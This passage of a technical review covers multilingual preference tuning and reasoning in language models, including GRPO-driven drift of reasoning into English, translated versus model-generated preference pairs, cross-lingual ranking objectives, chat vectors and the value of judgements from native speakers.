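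When Huang and colleagues added a reward for staying in the language of the problem, the German-trained model's average on MMath500 fell from 61.4% to 52.0%, below the English-trained model's 55.7%. Most of the German advantage therefore probably came from the freedom to reason in English. That freedom can't explain all of it, because the German-trained Qwen model also did better than the English-trained one on problems written in English. With SmolLM3, the English-trained model did slightly better on those problems, as one would expect. The researchers repeated the tests six times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

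The two experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest. Dobler and colleagues rewarded English reasoning directly, so their English-trained models also reasoned mainly in English on prompts in other languages, which removed the main advantage of German training. Huang and colleagues used a small KL penalty and only base models, which had no earlier post-training to lose. Where the designs overlap, the results roughly agree. In the smallest base model that Dobler and colleagues tested, training on any of the ten other languages gave an average gain on unseen tasks that was 0.4 to 1.5 points larger than the gain from training on English.

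Two of their failed runs support the same explanation. When trained on Chinese and Japanese prompts, the 4-billion-parameter base model kept reasoning in those languages despite the reward for reasoning in English. Its scores on unseen tasks rose by an average of 27.6 and 26.5 points, compared with 29.8 after English training. They rose by 30.2 to 31.0 points after training on German, French, Russian or Thai prompts, where the reward did get the model to reason in English.

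### Adding one language to English

These results suggest keeping English problems and adding another language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen2.5 in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* Training on 1,000 English mathematics problems gave an average accuracy of 54.24% across 11 languages. Adding Russian translations of the same problems raised the average to 57.87%, while adding 1,000 new English problems raised it to 55.82%.

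The gain was largest in low-resource languages, where the model was weakest. Accuracy there rose from 29.53% to 36.27%, even though the added language was Russian. English accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The reward favoured reasoning in the language of the problem, and fewer than 1% of answers were in the wrong language, so a switch to English can't explain the gain. Training on translations of the same problems also worked better than training on different problems in each language.

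Adding more languages brought smaller gains. This resembles Dang and colleagues' result with RLOO, where adding a few languages improved the others far more than training on English alone. More English data also helped. Training on 3,000 English problems reached 57.13%, close to the result for 1,000 problems in both English and Russian.

### How reasoning drifts into English

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, studied the switch to English directly and called it cross-lingual collapse. They used GRPO to train three small chat models on school arithmetic problems translated into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai or Ukrainian, and measured how many words of the reasoning were in the same language as the problem.

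Within one stretch of training, the share of Ukrainian words in Llama 3.2 3B's output fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while its accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. The training problems contained no English, so a model can stop using the user's language even without English-only training data. The language confusion in Llama 2 Chat's answers, by contrast, followed tuning on mostly English data.

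GRPO can produce this pattern because it compares each solution's reward with the group average. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Both English solutions are right, but only one of the Ukrainian ones is. The average reward is 0.375, so each English solution scores 0.625 above it, while the Ukrainian ones score an average of 0.21 below it. Training therefore makes English more likely on the next Ukrainian problem, even though the reward depends only on the final number. The next group then contains more English solutions, which reinforces the shift.

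A model is more likely to drift out of a language that had less pre-training text, but the amount of text doesn't reliably predict where this happens. Llama kept more than 94% of its words in the target language for Chinese and Japanese, and it stayed mostly in Thai too. Qwen2.5 1.5B collapsed to 8.3% in Thai but stayed almost entirely in Ukrainian. Small differences early in training may determine whether a model drifts. OLMo 2 1B, which its developers had pre-trained mainly on English, collapsed in all five languages.

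Harder problems can trigger the drift. Qwen kept 94.0% of its words in Korean when it trained on school arithmetic alone, but only 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems. This fits Sullivan and Koller's finding that drift arises on tasks the starting model can't already do.

Park and colleagues also tried to prevent the collapse in Llama's Ukrainian reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy in Ukrainian (%) | Ukrainian words in reasoning (%) |
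|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| Ukrainian problems | 70.9 | 0.3 |
| Same, sampling fewer unlikely words | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Same, at a lower temperature | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 |

Restricting which words the model could sample kept it in Ukrainian, presumably because it tried English solutions less often. Accuracy still rose by 10 to 12 points, about two thirds of the gain without restrictions, so much of the improvement did not depend on English. Adding a direct reward for Ukrainian likewise kept the model in Ukrainian and reduced the accuracy gain.

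### What reasoning in the user's language costs

The cost depends heavily on the language and on whether the model has practised reasoning in it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Matters*, measured it without any further training. They started each model's reasoning with a typical opening in the chosen language, such as "Okay" for English, and the model usually continued in that language. Averaged over four models, accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 was lower with reasoning in the user's language than with English reasoning:

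| Language of the problem | English reasoning (%) | User's language (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.7 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| Russian | 86.7 | 81.6 | 5.1 |
| Korean | 83.7 | 75.4 | 8.3 |
| Spanish | 88.0 | 72.5 | 15.5 |
| Telugu | 70.0 | 46.2 | 23.7 |
| Swahili | 57.4 | 25.9 | 31.5 |

The models behind these averages differed widely. QwQ-32B lost 12.2 points in Swahili and did slightly better in Spanish than in English, while a much smaller model lost 33.4 points in Spanish.

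Training reduces the performance lost by reasoning in the prompt's language instead of English. In Dobler and colleagues' experiment, models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language scored only 1.3 to 4.1 points lower, on average, than models rewarded for reasoning in English. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. But the researchers could train a model this way only if it already used the language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning, because GRPO can't reinforce something that never appears. Most of the post-trained Qwen3 models met this threshold only for Chinese. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how much performance such a model would lose if it were made to reason in Swahili.

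Some individual losses were large despite the small average. On hard mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 lost 12.7 points after training on German prompts with English reasoning, and 22.7 points when the reward favoured German reasoning. The same change for Russian increased the loss from 17.4 to 26.4 points.

English is not always the better choice. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a preview version of QwQ-32B, which often mixes Chinese and English. Forcing the model to use only Chinese on Chinese prompts lowered its accuracy by 5.6 points on MATH-500 but raised it on fill-in questions from Chinese university entrance exams. On questions about local customs, Tam and colleagues found that the local language helped slightly in Southern Europe and Oceania.

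Tam and colleagues found that QwQ-32B and a larger Qwen3 model usually reasoned in English but still gave the final answer in the user's language. This doesn't hurt a Swahili speaker who only wants the result, and it may make the answer more accurate. But a student who wants to follow the steps, or a teacher checking them, would need to read English.

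## Is preference data in each language needed, and where should it come from?

A model usually doesn't need preference data in a language it already handles well to improve generally in that language, though adding a few languages to the English data tends to help in most of the others. Developers can also get preference data cheaply by having the model write answers in each language and ranking them with a signal learned from English preferences. These methods help less in languages the model handles badly, and sometimes make its performance there worse. Local customs are a separate problem, because English judgements contain little information about them.

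### How many languages?

The broadest test of language mixtures used SFT, not preference tuning. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained five base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages. They did this for two tasks, school mathematics and API calling, for a total of 220 runs. In API calling, the model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted command for another program.

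The table compares models trained on English plus one other language with models trained on English alone. The counts follow from the number of models, tasks and language pairs.

| Test language | Two languages beat English alone | Median gain, API calling (points) | Median gain, mathematics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5% (35 of 40) | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Another non-English language | 74.4% (119 of 160) | 3.4 | 1.6 |
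| English | 75.0% (30 of 40) | 0.9 | 3.4 |

The two-language models also had twice as many training examples. The extra examples were translations of the same problems, so they added more training but no new mathematics. Each run could make up to six passes through its data, and the researchers kept the best version, so the English-only models probably didn't do worse just because their training was too short. Dang and colleagues kept the total number of prompts fixed in their preference-tuning experiment and still found a large benefit from adding four languages.

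As Dhaliwal and colleagues added more languages, scores in low-resource languages generally kept rising, while those in high-resource languages levelled off. Only the smallest model clearly got worse, and only on API calling, once the mixture went beyond four or five languages.

They also tested whether data from a mix of languages can replace data in the test language. For the larger model of each family, they compared training on English plus the test language with training on nine languages, excluding the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, the nine-language models did at least as well every time. In Bengali and Swahili, they matched the two-language models in only five of eight cases and never did better. On English tests, models trained on six or nine languages other than English matched the two-language models, so even English examples could be left out.

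These results apply only partly to preference data, because a preference pair often depends on tone or detail that translation can change, while the answer to a mathematics problem stays the same. Still, Dang and colleagues found much the same pattern with RLOO on ordinary prompts. Given both experiments, it is reasonable to start with a handful of varied languages and add others where tests show a need, most likely low-resource ones.

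### Translated pairs

Translating English pairs is the simplest way to get preference data in another language. The 2023 project Okapi translated both the prompts and the answers, according to *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025). Translation is cheap and needs no new annotators, but *CAPO* warns that the resulting data often carries over wording and biases from English.

Translationese, the awkward wording typical of translated text, should do more harm in SFT than in preference tuning, because SFT trains a model to copy it. If the same program translated both answers in a preference pair, they probably share much of the awkwardness, so the comparison teaches the model less of it.

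In *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues gave EuroLLM-9B, a chat model for European languages, further SFT on either English examples or translations of them into the test language. They then tested it on EuroEval, which covers reading, knowledge, common sense and grammar. Averaged over six languages, scores fell by about 1.8 points after SFT in English and 3.6 after SFT on translations. The translations led to lower scores than English did in five of the six languages. Poor translation may not be the reason, since training in Danish, for example, might change a model's Danish more than training in English does, even if the Danish is good.

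Translated examples can also help. *CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,500 correct mathematics solutions in English and their translations into four other languages. After SFT on this data, average accuracy over ten languages rose by 3.8 and 2.7 points in two Llama models but fell by 1.3 points in Qwen2.5 3B.

Lee and colleagues found losses in Swahili and Bengali after DPO on translated pairs, but their training also included a term for imitating the chosen answers, with four times the weight of the preference term. Some of the losses may therefore have come from imitating translated text rather than from comparing translated answers.

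Translation can do the most harm when it is used to label which answer is better. In their CM-Align experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method, Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding. The model translates its own English answer into Spanish, for example, and the method treats the translation as the chosen answer and the model's original Spanish answer as the rejected one. On general instructions, this cut the win-rate of Llama 3.2 3B against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 27.7% to 7.0% in Spanish and from 24.5% to 6.1% in French, but raised it from 64.1% to 72.9% in English. Yang and colleagues got a small average gain from the same method with Llama 3 8B, so the result depends on the model.

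Dang and colleagues did nearly the reverse, using the translated answer as the rejected one in most of their non-English pairs. DPO improved their model on average. The experiments differ in many other ways, but translated text looks safer as the rejected answer than as the preferred one.

### The model's own answers

A developer can instead translate only the prompts and let the model write the answers. For *CroCo*, Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into six other European languages. The model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the answer that the English-trained reward model scored highest became the chosen one. The rejected one was the answer whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt, so it was clearly worse but not always the worst.

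The method needs no human judgements beyond those used to train the reward model, but it needs 1.28 million generated answers per language. The table shows the change in average EuroEval score after training on all seven languages together. SFT used the original answers and their translations, while DPO used pairs of the model's own answers.

| Test language | EuroLLM-9B, SFT | EuroLLM-9B, DPO | Aya 3B, SFT | Aya 3B, DPO |
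|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | −8.5 | +1.1 | −4.6 | +0.1 |
| Dutch | −6.5 | 0.0 | −10.8 | +0.3 |
| English | −3.9 | +0.3 | −7.9 | +0.4 |
| French | −6.6 | +0.8 | −7.2 | −0.3 |
| German | −3.8 | +1.2 | −6.9 | −0.1 |
| Italian | −9.9 | −1.3 | −11.3 | +0.6 |
| Spanish | −4.8 | +0.9 | −3.8 | −0.5 |

SFT lowered every score, while DPO left most of them almost unchanged. DPO never lowered a language's average by more than 1.3 points, including in the runs that trained on one language at a time.

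Translationese can't explain all of the SFT losses. When the researchers used SFT on each model's own highest-scoring answers, Aya still lost 4.5 to 10.5 points after training on all languages. EuroLLM did much better, with changes from −2.7 to +5.0 points. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. It was 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO, and a lower rate might have reduced the losses.

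The benefit of DPO was clearer in open-ended answers. With a Qwen model as judge, the tuned EuroLLM had a length-controlled win-rate of 53.8% to 58.4% against the original across the seven languages, and the tuned Aya had 55.5% to 66.3%. With a Mistral model as judge, Aya's results were less favourable, and the original did better in English and, narrowly, in Danish. The researchers did not ask people to compare the answers.

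Another part of the experiment compares English-only DPO with DPO in the test language. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's average score on tests in each language:

| Test language | DPO in English only | DPO in the test language |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |

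English-only DPO lowered no score by more than 0.7 points, so it caused little or no alignment tax in these languages. DPO in the test language raised scores by an average of 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for English-only DPO, but without Italian the averages are 0.3 and 0.6. These tests measure ability more than the quality of chat answers, and preference data in the test language may matter more for chat quality.

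Zhang and colleagues also tuned EuroLLM separately in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. The Qwen judge preferred the tuned model's answers in all four. These languages have much less text available than French or German. But they are all European languages written in the Latin alphabet, and EuroLLM was built for European languages, so the result may not extend to Telugu.

### Judging Spanish answers by an English prompt

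In Yang and colleagues' method, implicit cross-lingual rewarding, a model tuned with DPO on English preferences scores its own Spanish answers. The score is the reward implied by the model's probabilities, so the method doesn't need a separate reward model.

The researchers made these scores more accurate by pairing each Spanish answer with the English version of its prompt. They added an instruction to answer only in Spanish, then calculated

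reward = β × log( p(answer | English prompt) / p₀(answer | English prompt) ) − α × length

where p is the probability under the English-tuned model and p₀ the probability under the SFT model it came from. The last term penalises long answers, and α sets its strength.

Suppose β is 0.1 and English preference tuning has raised the log-probability of one Spanish answer from −100 to −90 and that of another, equally long, from −105 to −103. Before the length penalty, each answer's reward is β times its increase, which gives 1.0 and 0.2, so the first becomes the chosen answer. The model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair for another round of DPO, again with the prompt in Spanish.

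To check the rewards, the researchers had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs per language. In English, the rewards agreed with GPT-4o 71% of the time. Across Spanish, Russian, German and French, agreement averaged 65% with the English prompt and 56% with the prompt in the answer's own language. When the model first translated its answers into English, agreement fell to 47%, which is no better than chance. The English-tuned model therefore judged answers in other languages best when the prompt was in English and the answer was left untranslated.

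Two rounds of training on 3,000 prompts per language raised the average length-controlled win-rate in those four languages from 11.0% to 17.5%, and the English win-rate from 17.2% to 21.2%. Averaged over all five languages, scores on the standard tests ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA rose by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, less than the tests' margins of error. Like *CroCo*, the experiment suggests that preference tuning on a model's own answers in several languages can improve chat without much loss of ability.

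The method works less well in languages the model writes poorly, because even the best of ten bad Swahili answers may still be bad. This may be why Swahili gained much less than Thai in the same researchers' test of low-resource languages. The researchers leave cultural differences to future work.

### Ranking English and other answers together

Ordinary DPO pairs compare two answers in the same language, so they don't directly teach a model which language to use. Lee and colleagues address this with Cross-lingual Ranking Preference Optimization (CRPO). For each prompt in, say, Swahili, the method ranks four answers and gives each a value:

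1. the better answer in Swahili (9)
2. the better answer in English (7)
3. the worse answer in Swahili (5)
4. the worse answer in English (4)

Every pair of answers in the list contributes to the loss:

weight × log( 1 + exp( −(s(higher) − s(lower)) ) )

Here s is the implied reward from DPO, β × log(p/p₀). The weight grows with the difference between the two values and depends on how the model currently ranks the answers. The better Swahili answer differs in value from the worse one by 4 and from the better English answer by 2, so the method rewards quality more than language but trains the model on both. The method also keeps the imitation term for the better Swahili answer.

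The researchers used 3,000 English pairs and translations of them by GPT-5. The table shows length-controlled win-rates against the SFT versions, where 50% again means no change:

| Language | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 64.2 | 62.5 | 62.8 |
| Indonesian | 63.8 | 68.0 | 66.8 |
| Korean | 63.0 | 68.5 | 62.9 |
| Swahili | 44.1 | 61.8 | 50.8 |
| Bengali | 37.5 | 53.9 | 48.7 |

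All 15 results are better than with ordinary DPO on the same data. The largest improvement is in Bengali with Mistral, where the win-rate nearly doubled from 24.6%, but this only brought the model back to about where it started. A better training objective can therefore limit the damage, but it doesn't replace knowledge of the language. English answers improved in every run, with win-rates from 50.6% to 64.2%.

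How strongly to favor answers in the user's language over better answers in English may depend on the language. When the researchers ranked the worse answer in the user's language above the better English one, Llama 3's win-rate rose from 61.9% to 67.4% in Swahili but fell by about two points in Chinese, Korean and Indonesian. For a language the model tends not to answer in, training it harder to use that language may be worth some loss in the quality signal.

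### Dealing with unreliable pairs

Automatically built preference pairs can have the wrong answer marked as better. To try to avoid this, CM-Align has the model write 30 English answers to a prompt and uses the one most consistent with the others as a reference. In Spanish, for example, the answer closest to the reference becomes the chosen one, and the most different becomes the rejected one.

For mathematics, "closest" means having the same final number. With Llama 3.2 3B, 92% of the pairs had a correct chosen answer and a wrong rejected one, compared with 14% when Zhang and colleagues picked answers at random. Average accuracy over ten languages rose from 58.8% to 65.1%, with a gain of nearly seven points in the five languages that had no training data, including Swahili and Bengali.

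For general instructions, the method instead measures how similar an answer's meaning is to the English reference. This also raised win-rates, but it is riskier because a Korean answer that sensibly follows Korean custom could be labeled as the rejected one for differing from that reference.

CAPO changes DPO's loss rather than the preference pairs, leaving out the starting model and adding a term based on the ratio log p(chosen) / log p(rejected). Pokharel and colleagues used 800 pairs in which the chosen answer is a machine translation corrected by a person and the rejected answer is the uncorrected version. On translated MT-Bench conversations in seven languages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.03 out of 10 before tuning, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO.

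The CAPO paper describes the ratio of the chosen answer's log-probability to the rejected answer's as a measure of confidence that grows as the model favours the chosen answer more. As printed, the ratio shrinks instead, because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −50, the ratio is 0.8. If the values are swapped, so that the model favours the rejected answer, it is 1.25. CAPO may still work, but probably not for the reason the paper gives. Its preference pairs come from human corrections, but those corrections show what makes a translation better rather than how to make a chat answer more helpful.

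### Adding the effect of English tuning to another model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, use no new preference data at all. They start with a base model that someone has pre-trained further in another language, then add the difference between Llama 2 Chat and its base model:

new chat model = further pre-trained model + (Llama 2 Chat − Llama 2 base model)

The calculation applies to each parameter separately. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in Llama 2 Chat and 0.46 in the Chinese version. The difference between Llama 2 Chat and the base model is 0.03, so the new value is 0.46 + 0.03 = 0.49. The chat vector is the set of these differences for all parameters.

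The researchers pre-trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then made several versions of it. GPT-4 scored the versions' answers to 80 translated questions on a scale from 0 to 10. An OpenAI model also checked their answers to two sets of 200 safety prompts, one about insults and one about crime.

| Version | Score for general questions | Unsafe answers, insults (%) | Unsafe answers, crime (%) |
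|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pre-training, then Chinese SFT | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 |
| Chinese pre-training, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Chinese pre-training and SFT, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat with Chinese pre-training and SFT | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

Adding the chat vector to the pre-trained model worked better than Chinese SFT, and using both worked best. The order also mattered. Llama 2 Chat seems to have lost some of its chat ability when it was trained further in Chinese, and adding the vector at the end avoided this. It also preserved English ability. In an experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the version with Chinese SFT scored 1.64 on the English questions, while the one with the chat vector scored 7.04.

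But the vector can also carry over Llama 2 Chat's tendency to answer in English. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese model, Chinese-LLaMA, the model answered only 65.0% of general questions and 20.9% of safety prompts in Chinese. Adding only half the vector raised both figures above 99%, but the quality score fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe answers to insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half the vector worked well in a version that had already been through Chinese SFT, which scored 7.89 and always answered in Chinese. The effect may differ by language, since a Korean version of Llama 2 with the full vector answered every general question in Korean.

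The vector therefore contains helpfulness, refusals and a tendency towards English, and scaling it down weakens all three. The method requires a base model and a chat model with matching parameters, and enough text for further pre-training, so it is a poor option for the languages with the least text.

### Judgements by speakers

The chat methods above use preferences from English data or from other language models. These methods can transfer a preference for clear, complete answers, but to establish whether Bengali speakers would find an answer rude, developers need judgements from those speakers.

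Collections of such judgements exist, including the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. How they compare with translated preferences is hard to estimate, because none of the tuning experiments above tests preferences from native speakers against translated ones. A fair test would tune two copies of the same model, one on each source, with the same number of pairs, then ask other speakers to judge the answers.

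Some evidence suggests that existing chat models are poor substitutes for these judges. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) examined the internal numbers that models produce when reading chosen and rejected answers. With standard preference datasets, the averages for the two groups of answers were further apart after SFT and preference tuning. With PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the averages were distinct in the pre-trained model but much closer together, or no longer distinct, in the tuned one. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that tuned models may be unable to recognise preferences that differ from those they learned. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two groups overlap heavily even where their averages differ.

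They also propose a way to do preference tuning with few human judgements. They collect up to 500 preference pairs from the people concerned and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's internal activations. The probe then labels about 50,000 other pairs for preference tuning. On one standard dataset, the probe agreed with the annotators 57% to 62% of the time, close to the 63% agreement among the annotators themselves.

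With the same 500 human labels, this method worked better than tuning on those labels alone. However, the main tuning experiments used three standard datasets, so they don't show that the method can tune a model to the preferences of people in a particular country. The probe predicted human preferences with 65% to 69% accuracy in seven languages, including Japanese and Russian, but none of the seven is low-resource.

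If it works for other groups, it wouldn't cost much. At Outlier's top Telugu rate, three judgements on each of 500 pairs would cost $1,875 before the platform's fee. That is still about three times as many pairs as HelpSteer3-Preference has for Indonesian.

### What each source can preserve

A model can learn from preference data only the differences between the paired responses. The table shows what this limit and the results above imply for each data source.

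| Source | General helpfulness | Reply language | Low-resource ability | Local norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs | Gains in well-supported languages | Little direct training | Losses in Swahili and Bengali | Mostly those in the English data |
| The model's own answers, ranked by an English signal | Gains, with little loss on standard tests | Improves only if the ranking penalises the wrong language | Small gains where the model writes poorly | Mostly those in the English signal |
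| English and other answers ranked together | Larger gains than DPO on the same pairs | Direct training | Less damage than DPO, but still some losses | Mostly those in the English data |
| Chat vector | Gains after further pre-training | May bring back English replies | Needs text for further pre-training | Mostly those of the original chat model |
| Judgements by speakers | Depends on the number and quality of judgements | Annotators can mark down the wrong language | Limited by how well the model writes the language | The most direct evidence |

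Developers can combine these sources. They could rank the model's own answers for requests such as explaining photosynthesis, where a good answer is much the same in every language. They could pay speakers to judge the prompts where English preferences are most likely to mislead, such as how to address a customer in Korean or what to give at a Pakistani wedding. In a language the model can barely write, more pre-training text should probably come first, since even a perfect judge can only choose among answers the model can produce.
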